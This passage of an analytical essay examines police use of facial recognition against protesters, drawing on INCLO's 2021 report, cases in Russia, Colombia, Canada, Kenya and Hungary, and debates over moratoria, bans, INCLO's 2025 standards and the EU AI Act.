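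The court expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general, and it accepted that fighting crime depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, says the court treats the technology as highly intrusive but not in itself inconsistent with fundamental rights.

Glukhin's case is the best support for McPhail's argument. The software seems to have identified the right man, and a less accurate system might have missed him. The case also weakens the assurance that watchlists are narrow. The Russian government told the court that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons, yet police apparently used the cameras to find him.

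### Bogotá

On 20 November 2019, the day before mass protests against President Iván Duque, news emerged that a police helicopter with facial recognition would patrol Bogotá. Police said they wanted to identify people who might cause violence. According to the reports, the cameras could detect facial features from 15 km away and recognise people who had covered their faces.

A distance of 15 km is hard to believe. Even in perfectly still air, a camera would need a lens about a metre wide to make out details one centimetre across from that far away. A face is only about 15 cm across, so the picture would still be very coarse.

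INCLO found no evidence that the cameras had helped in criminal cases. Dejusticia, its Colombian member, asked the prosecutor's office how many investigations had come from the helicopter patrols, and the office said it did not have the information.

The helicopter could still have kept people at home, because deterrence depends on what protesters believe about the technology. Dejusticia suspects that the announcement was meant to do this, since the police had already been flying the helicopter for more than three years. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it, because police might also announce a patrol to discourage violence. Hundreds of thousands of people protested anyway, and nobody knows how many more would have come without the announcement.

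### Canada

Canadian police kept quiet about using facial recognition. In 2020, forces across the country admitted they had tried Clearview AI, many of them after denying it. In many cases, individual units had apparently started using it without their chiefs' permission. Toronto's police had also been searching their own mugshots with facial recognition for more than a year before the public found out in 2019.

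Clearview removes most of the protection that a narrow list gives, because its database of scraped photographs could include people who have never met a police officer. Police could use a single photograph of a demonstration to search for anyone in it. INCLO gives no example of Canadian police doing this to protesters.

When INCLO published its report, Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner was still investigating Clearview, and McPhail expected a finding against the company. Within weeks, in February 2021, the Commissioner and three provincial regulators found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting billions of images without consent, and described its service as mass surveillance. Clearview replied that the images were public and that Canadian law did not apply to it.

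In June 2021 the Commissioner also found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using Clearview. The force had first told the Commissioner's office that it was not using the service, although records showed hundreds of searches. It disputed the legal conclusion but agreed to follow the recommendations. The denial supports McPhail's point about secrecy, since neither the people in the database nor the regulator could object to searches they did not know about.

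### Kenya

INCLO's Kenyan story is about cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa, which had 1,800 in 2014 and 2,100 by 2019. Police launched a facial recognition system in September 2018. Martin Mavenjina writes that they can use it without a court's permission or anyone's consent, and that the government had been slow to implement the 2019 Data Protection Act. He also reports that the cameras have been used to monitor peaceful protesters in Nairobi, which "may explain" why police arrested some human rights defenders during or after demonstrations. He does not describe any such arrest that resulted from a face match, and police can identify protest organisers in many other ways.

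The 10% rise in reported crime between 2014 and 2017 cannot show whether the facial recognition system works, because the 2017 total predates its launch and the 2014 total comes from the year in which police deployed the first cameras. Nairobi's population also rose by about 40% between the 2009 and 2019 censuses, or roughly 10% every three years, so the number of crimes per resident may not have changed.

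### Evidence for a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or protest because they expect to be watched or punished. The stories in INCLO's 2021 report give good reasons to expect this effect, but none identifies a person who stayed away from a protest because of facial recognition. In Glukhin, the European Court of Human Rights held only that using the technology against peaceful protesters "could" have this effect. The court quoted a 2020 report by the UN human rights chief, which stated that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear being identified, but the quoted passage gives no figures.

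INCLO cites a 2024 article that draws on qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Daragh Murray, who co-wrote the report on the London trials, wrote it with others. Such research can show how people change their behaviour when they feel watched, but not how many do, and the article is about surveillance in general, not facial recognition specifically. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. This is direct evidence about the technology, though people do not always do what they tell a survey.

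The best evidence about actual behaviour comes from internet use. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Cameras could plausibly deter some protesters in the same way, but reading an article in private is very different from joining a crowd. Surveillance may even provoke people into turning out. Budapest Pride drew a record crowd in 2025, after Hungary authorised the use of facial recognition against people who attended.

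Comparing turnout at similar protests with and without announced facial recognition would help show whether it deters people, but total turnout could hide a change in who came. Migrants and public employees, for instance, may have more to lose from being identified than other protesters, and they could stay home even as the crowd grows.

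## Legal safeguards, moratoria and bans

INCLO's joint demands in 2021 were modest compared with the harms it described. In its report's introduction, INCLO calls for public, democratic debate and "robust laws", and in the conclusion it adds that legal frameworks should ensure transparency, accountability and proper security. The report has no list of recommendations and no joint call for a moratorium or a ban. A moratorium suspends use for a set time or until the authorities meet stated conditions, while a ban has no planned end.

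INCLO questions whether collecting everyone's facial data can be necessary and proportionate, meaning that a legitimate aim requires it and justifies the level of intrusion. If it cannot be, that would support a ban on scanning crowds, but INCLO does not reach that conclusion.

### What the members wanted

Individual members were already asking for very different things:

| Country | Who made the demand | Demand by January 2021 |
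|---|---|---|
| Hungary | HCLU | A precise law that refers specifically to FRT |
| Kenya | KHRC | Legislation and policy to regulate FRT |
| Australia | HRLC | Changes to a bill that it considered dangerously insufficient |
| Ireland | ICCL | No facial recognition cameras at a children's hospital |
| India | Several groups | Withdrawal of the national police system |
| United States | ACLU | An end to police use, and more community oversight in Detroit |
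| Canada | CCLA | A moratorium until there has been public debate and better regulation |
| United Kingdom | Liberty | A ban in public places |

HCLU's demand was among the mildest, perhaps because Hungary seemed to use the technology little, with only four arrests reported for 2018. Remport wrote that Hungary's rules on personal data did not mention facial recognition, but this seems to overlook an important law. *Legal analysis*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, cites a 2015 Hungarian act on a facial image register and a system for searching it. HCLU itself helped write the analysis, according to Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*.

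In Hungary, legal limits on facial recognition did not protect people for long. The authorities could use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence until March 2025, when parliament took less than 24 hours to allow it for every infraction, however minor, and to ban LGBTQ+ demonstrations such as Budapest Pride. Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, reports that police let Pride go ahead in June 2026, after a change of government, although the ban was still in force. In October, according to Bayer (2026) in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, parliament voted 139 to 51 to soften the child protection law behind the ban. It is unclear whether the expanded facial recognition power survives.

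Australia shows that asking for better safeguards can work. In 2017 the federal and regional governments agreed to share driving licence photographs through a central hub. A 2018 bill would have let agencies search these photographs without a warrant and without the knowledge of the people they looked up. HRLC accepted that a law could govern such searches but argued that the bill was inadequate. In October 2019 a parliamentary committee agreed and recommended redrafting it around privacy, transparency and robust safeguards. In December 2023 Parliament passed a much narrower law that mainly permits one-to-one checks and reserves one-to-many searches for protecting people with assumed identities, such as undercover officers.

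In India, the National Crime Records Bureau wanted a national facial recognition system that 2,500 police users could search at once, including from their phones. Bidders would lose points if their software could not recognise people in face masks, even though some studies had found error rates of up to 50% on partly covered faces. Several groups sent the government legal notices asking it to withdraw the plan, and Seem objected that India had no data protection law to limit how police used the data. India passed such a law in 2023, but it lets the government exempt its agencies. It is unclear how far the national system has progressed.

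The Irish dispute concerned cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese company that critics accuse of helping to monitor Uighurs in Xinjiang. The health minister said that fewer than 3% of the cameras bought for the children's hospital were potentially capable of high-definition facial recognition. Ireland's data protection regulator warned the hospital that it would have to assess the risks before using the technology. Farries and ICCL opposed installing the systems at all. The debate has since shifted to the police. In December 2023 the government published a draft bill to let them search recorded images using facial recognition, but it had not become law by mid-2025.

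By January 2021, the ACLU could cite bans on police use of facial recognition in six US cities: San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland in California, and Cambridge, Springfield and Somerville in Massachusetts. Amazon and Microsoft had also paused sales of the technology to police, but had not said whether this applied to federal agencies.

A city council can reverse its ban, as New Orleans partly did in 2022. A city ban also needs to cover searches by other agencies. The Michigan State Police ran the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, so a ban that only stopped Detroit's officers from running their own software would not have protected him.

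### The call for a moratorium in 2022

The network took a much harder line in a June 2022 submission to the UN human rights office, *The right to privacy in the digital age*. In it, Farries and Cronin (2022) cite the 2021 report and argue that legislation cannot adequately safeguard police use of FRT for mass surveillance. They see no circumstances in which police could currently introduce it safely, and they call for a full moratorium. The submission lists 14 participating members, including HCLU and HRLC, which had previously sought better laws. Only HRLN, the Indian member, is missing.

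Farries and Cronin argue that a law would not be enough. Better accuracy would not stop police from concentrating on minority neighbourhoods. Authorities had already been lax about data protection when using ordinary cameras, number plate readers and drones. Police are also likely to find new purposes for the technology once they have it.

The report's best evidence that governments can quickly extend surveillance tools to new uses is an app Colombia introduced during the pandemic, although it did not involve facial recognition. The app was meant to provide health information, but the government then added location tracking and eventually made it a "mobility passport".

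Campaigners who object that surveillance lacks a legal basis also risk prompting legislators to provide one, as happened in an Israeli example in the submission. ACRI won a court ruling in April 2020 that the security service needed specific legislation to track Covid patients. Parliament then passed a law allowing the tracking. Requiring legislation still has some value because it forces a public decision.

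None of this proves that legislation must fail. Australia's government, for instance, had to settle for a much narrower scheme than it wanted. The argument is also in some tension with the demand for a moratorium, which normally ends once certain conditions are met. If no law could make police use safe, it is hard to see what those conditions would be. The word "currently" leaves open the possibility of such a law, but Farries and Cronin do not describe what would have to change.

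The scope is also unclear. The argument is about mass surveillance, but the moratorium would apply to police facial recognition generally. Searching a database for one shoplifter means comparing that person with everyone in it, but doesn't involve scanning a crowd. Pausing such searches needs a separate argument, and the wrongful arrests in the United States provide one.

### A ban and 18 minimum standards

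In their 2025 principles, which Farries helped draft, Cronin and colleagues state that police should be banned from using facial recognition. They also set out 18 standards for police who use it anyway. These standards include searches that another force or a private company runs for the police, which a narrow city ban would not cover.

Before using a system, police would need a specific law that people can understand. It would have to forbid certain uses outright, such as identifying peaceful protesters, journalists' sources or people near polling stations. Police would also have to:

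- assess the effect on every fundamental right, with evidence that the system is necessary and that less intrusive methods would not work;
- consult the public, including the communities most affected, and be willing to cancel the plan;
- publish the system's error rates and explain who is in the database and why;
- check that they could change supplier without prohibitive cost;
- wait until an independent body with the power to shut the system down is in place.

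The ninth principle prohibits live facial recognition, and its full wording also rules out running the software on recorded video. It probably allows searches with a still from a video, because Cronin and colleagues cite Detroit's police policy as an example of the rule, and Detroit's police search with stills.

For the searches that remain, an officer would need a judge's permission. In an emergency, a senior officer outside the investigation could approve the search, but police would have to ask a judge within 48 hours. A trained officer who is not investigating the case would run the search and record the result. Police could not question or arrest anyone based on the match alone, or put anyone in a lineup because of the match. The lineup rule is stricter than Detroit's settlement, which forbids only lineups based solely on a match. Either rule would have prevented the lineup that led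 to Williams's arrest.

Anyone whom police question, arrest or charge after a search would be entitled to see the original picture, any edited versions and the full list of candidates. In June 2023, a New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant similar information in *State v. Arteaga*. Cronin and colleagues would also require disclosure of the data used to train the software and a working copy for the defence to test. This would help a defendant discover, for example, that other algorithms had returned different people. Suppliers would probably resist to protect their trade secrets.

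Under one of the definitions, police could not introduce a system if an assessment found its results "biased, directly or indirectly" against any protected group. The definition sets no minimum size for the bias, and even the best algorithms show small differences between groups, so a strict reading might exclude every product on the market.

The definition of misidentification is too narrow. It covers only cases in which a human reviewer picks the wrong person from a list of candidates and the police then act on that choice. The detention of the woman in Buenos Aires would not appear in the misidentification statistics, because the system found the right person. The principles do require a yearly audit of every database, which might have caught the expired warrant.

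A group can consistently want a ban and publish minimum standards, just as someone who opposes the death penalty can insist on fair trials for people who face it. Cronin and colleagues present the standards as a way to reduce harm and build support for restrictions, and say that meeting them would not make police use acceptable.

The combination carries a political risk, because a government could adopt only the easier standards, such as annual reports, and present its system as meeting human rights principles. Cronin and colleagues ask whether training and oversight could become a box-ticking exercise that gives police permission to use the technology. The standards also make a total ban harder to argue for. If police followed all 18, most of the harms in the 2021 stories would become much less likely, and INCLO would have to show that the remaining harms still outweighed the benefits.

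There is little evidence of how people outside the network have received the principles. The session that introduced them at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, had a moderator and two panellists from INCLO member organisations. An INCLO employee wrote the session report that IGF (2025) published. It recommends using the principles to evaluate local policies and support legal challenges, but does not mention any government or police force that has adopted them.

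### The case for regulated use

The British government has made one of the clearest cases for police facial recognition. In December 2025 Sarah Jones, the policing minister, called it the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. Supporters can point to London's recent figures, in which arrests far outnumber false alerts. They can also argue that a ban would stop police from using the technology to look for an abducted child or a known attacker, where the benefit is greatest and few people would object to a search. On this view, the law should limit the technology to serious cases and make police answer for mistakes.

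Courts and official rights bodies have mostly taken a similar position. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal wanted clearer rules, and FRA has called for safeguards in national law.

INCLO replies that the safeguards tend to fail in practice. Police promise that a human will check every match, but Cronin and colleagues describe how Detroit police held Michael Oliver for almost three days. A witness had picked him out of a lineup after a face search, even though Oliver has a tattoo on his face and the man in the suspect's photograph did not. They also cite a report that only 5% of the 200 FBI agents who used facial recognition, or about ten people, had taken the bureau's course on it. In Britain, police put up signs around live cameras, but often too close to them for people to easily avoid the area.

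These failures show that many existing safeguards are weak, but they do not show that stronger ones would fail. Better training and a ban on lineups based on face matches would address the first two failures. The harder objection is that a government can change the rules once the system is in place, as Hungary did. The same parliamentary majority could repeal a ban, but a ban offers more protection in one respect, because a government that wanted to identify protesters would first have to build the system rather than extend access to an existing one.

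Cronin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the risks outweigh "any possible benefits". They write that there is "scant evidence" that the technology improves people's lives, but that doesn't show it has no benefits. They also do not compare the harms with the results of a tightly limited system, such as one that police could use only to find missing children. Their case is much stronger against routine live scanning.

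### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, falls between INCLO's standards and ordinary police practice. The European Parliament had called for a ban on police facial recognition in public places in a non-binding resolution in 2021, but the final law contains exceptions:

| Issue | INCLO's 2025 standards | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live use by police in public | Prohibited | Prohibited, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes |
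| Permission for live use | Not applicable | A judge or independent authority, within 24 hours if urgent |
| Permission for a retrospective search | A judge, within 48 hours if urgent | A judge or administrative authority within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect |
| Acting on a match | Needs independent evidence, and no lineup | No decision with adverse legal effects based only on the match |

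The searches behind the American wrongful arrests were mostly attempts to identify an unknown suspect. Under the exception for first identifications, a similar search in Europe might not need a judge's permission. The European rules on retrospective searches were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Hungary could provide the first real test of the ban on live use. Its checks on matches are weakest for infractions, the least serious offences. In serious cases, two experts at a forensic institute must independently agree on a match. For infractions, police can connect to the system directly. It returns the five closest matches from a register built largely from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and the police choose among them.

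The system analyses still images, so Hungary could argue that it is not live. EDRi argues that the AI Act also covers identification after a short delay. The Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left. If police identify a marcher from a photograph while the marcher is still in the crowd, the use could count as live. EDRi also argues that attending a banned march is close enough to a criminal offence for the prohibition to apply, even though Hungarian law classes it as an infraction.

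The argument about timing is persuasive, but it depends on what the police did. EDRi acknowledges that parts of its account rest on assumptions, and it asked the Hungarian police for the facts. ECNL, another of the groups behind the analysis, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. The sightings suggest that police were prepared to use the technology, but do not establish that they identified anyone on the spot. More than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate, yet a year later ECNL described the use of facial recognition in Hungary as still unchallenged.

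The UK is outside the AI Act and had no specific law on police facial recognition when its government began consulting on one in December 2025. Police in England and Wales relied on their general powers, on data protection, equality and human rights law, and on their own policies. The government asked how serious an offence should be before police could use the technology, and it proposed a single body to oversee them. Such a law could satisfy INCLO's demands for a specific legal basis and independent oversight, but not its demand to end live use, which ministers said they wanted to expand.
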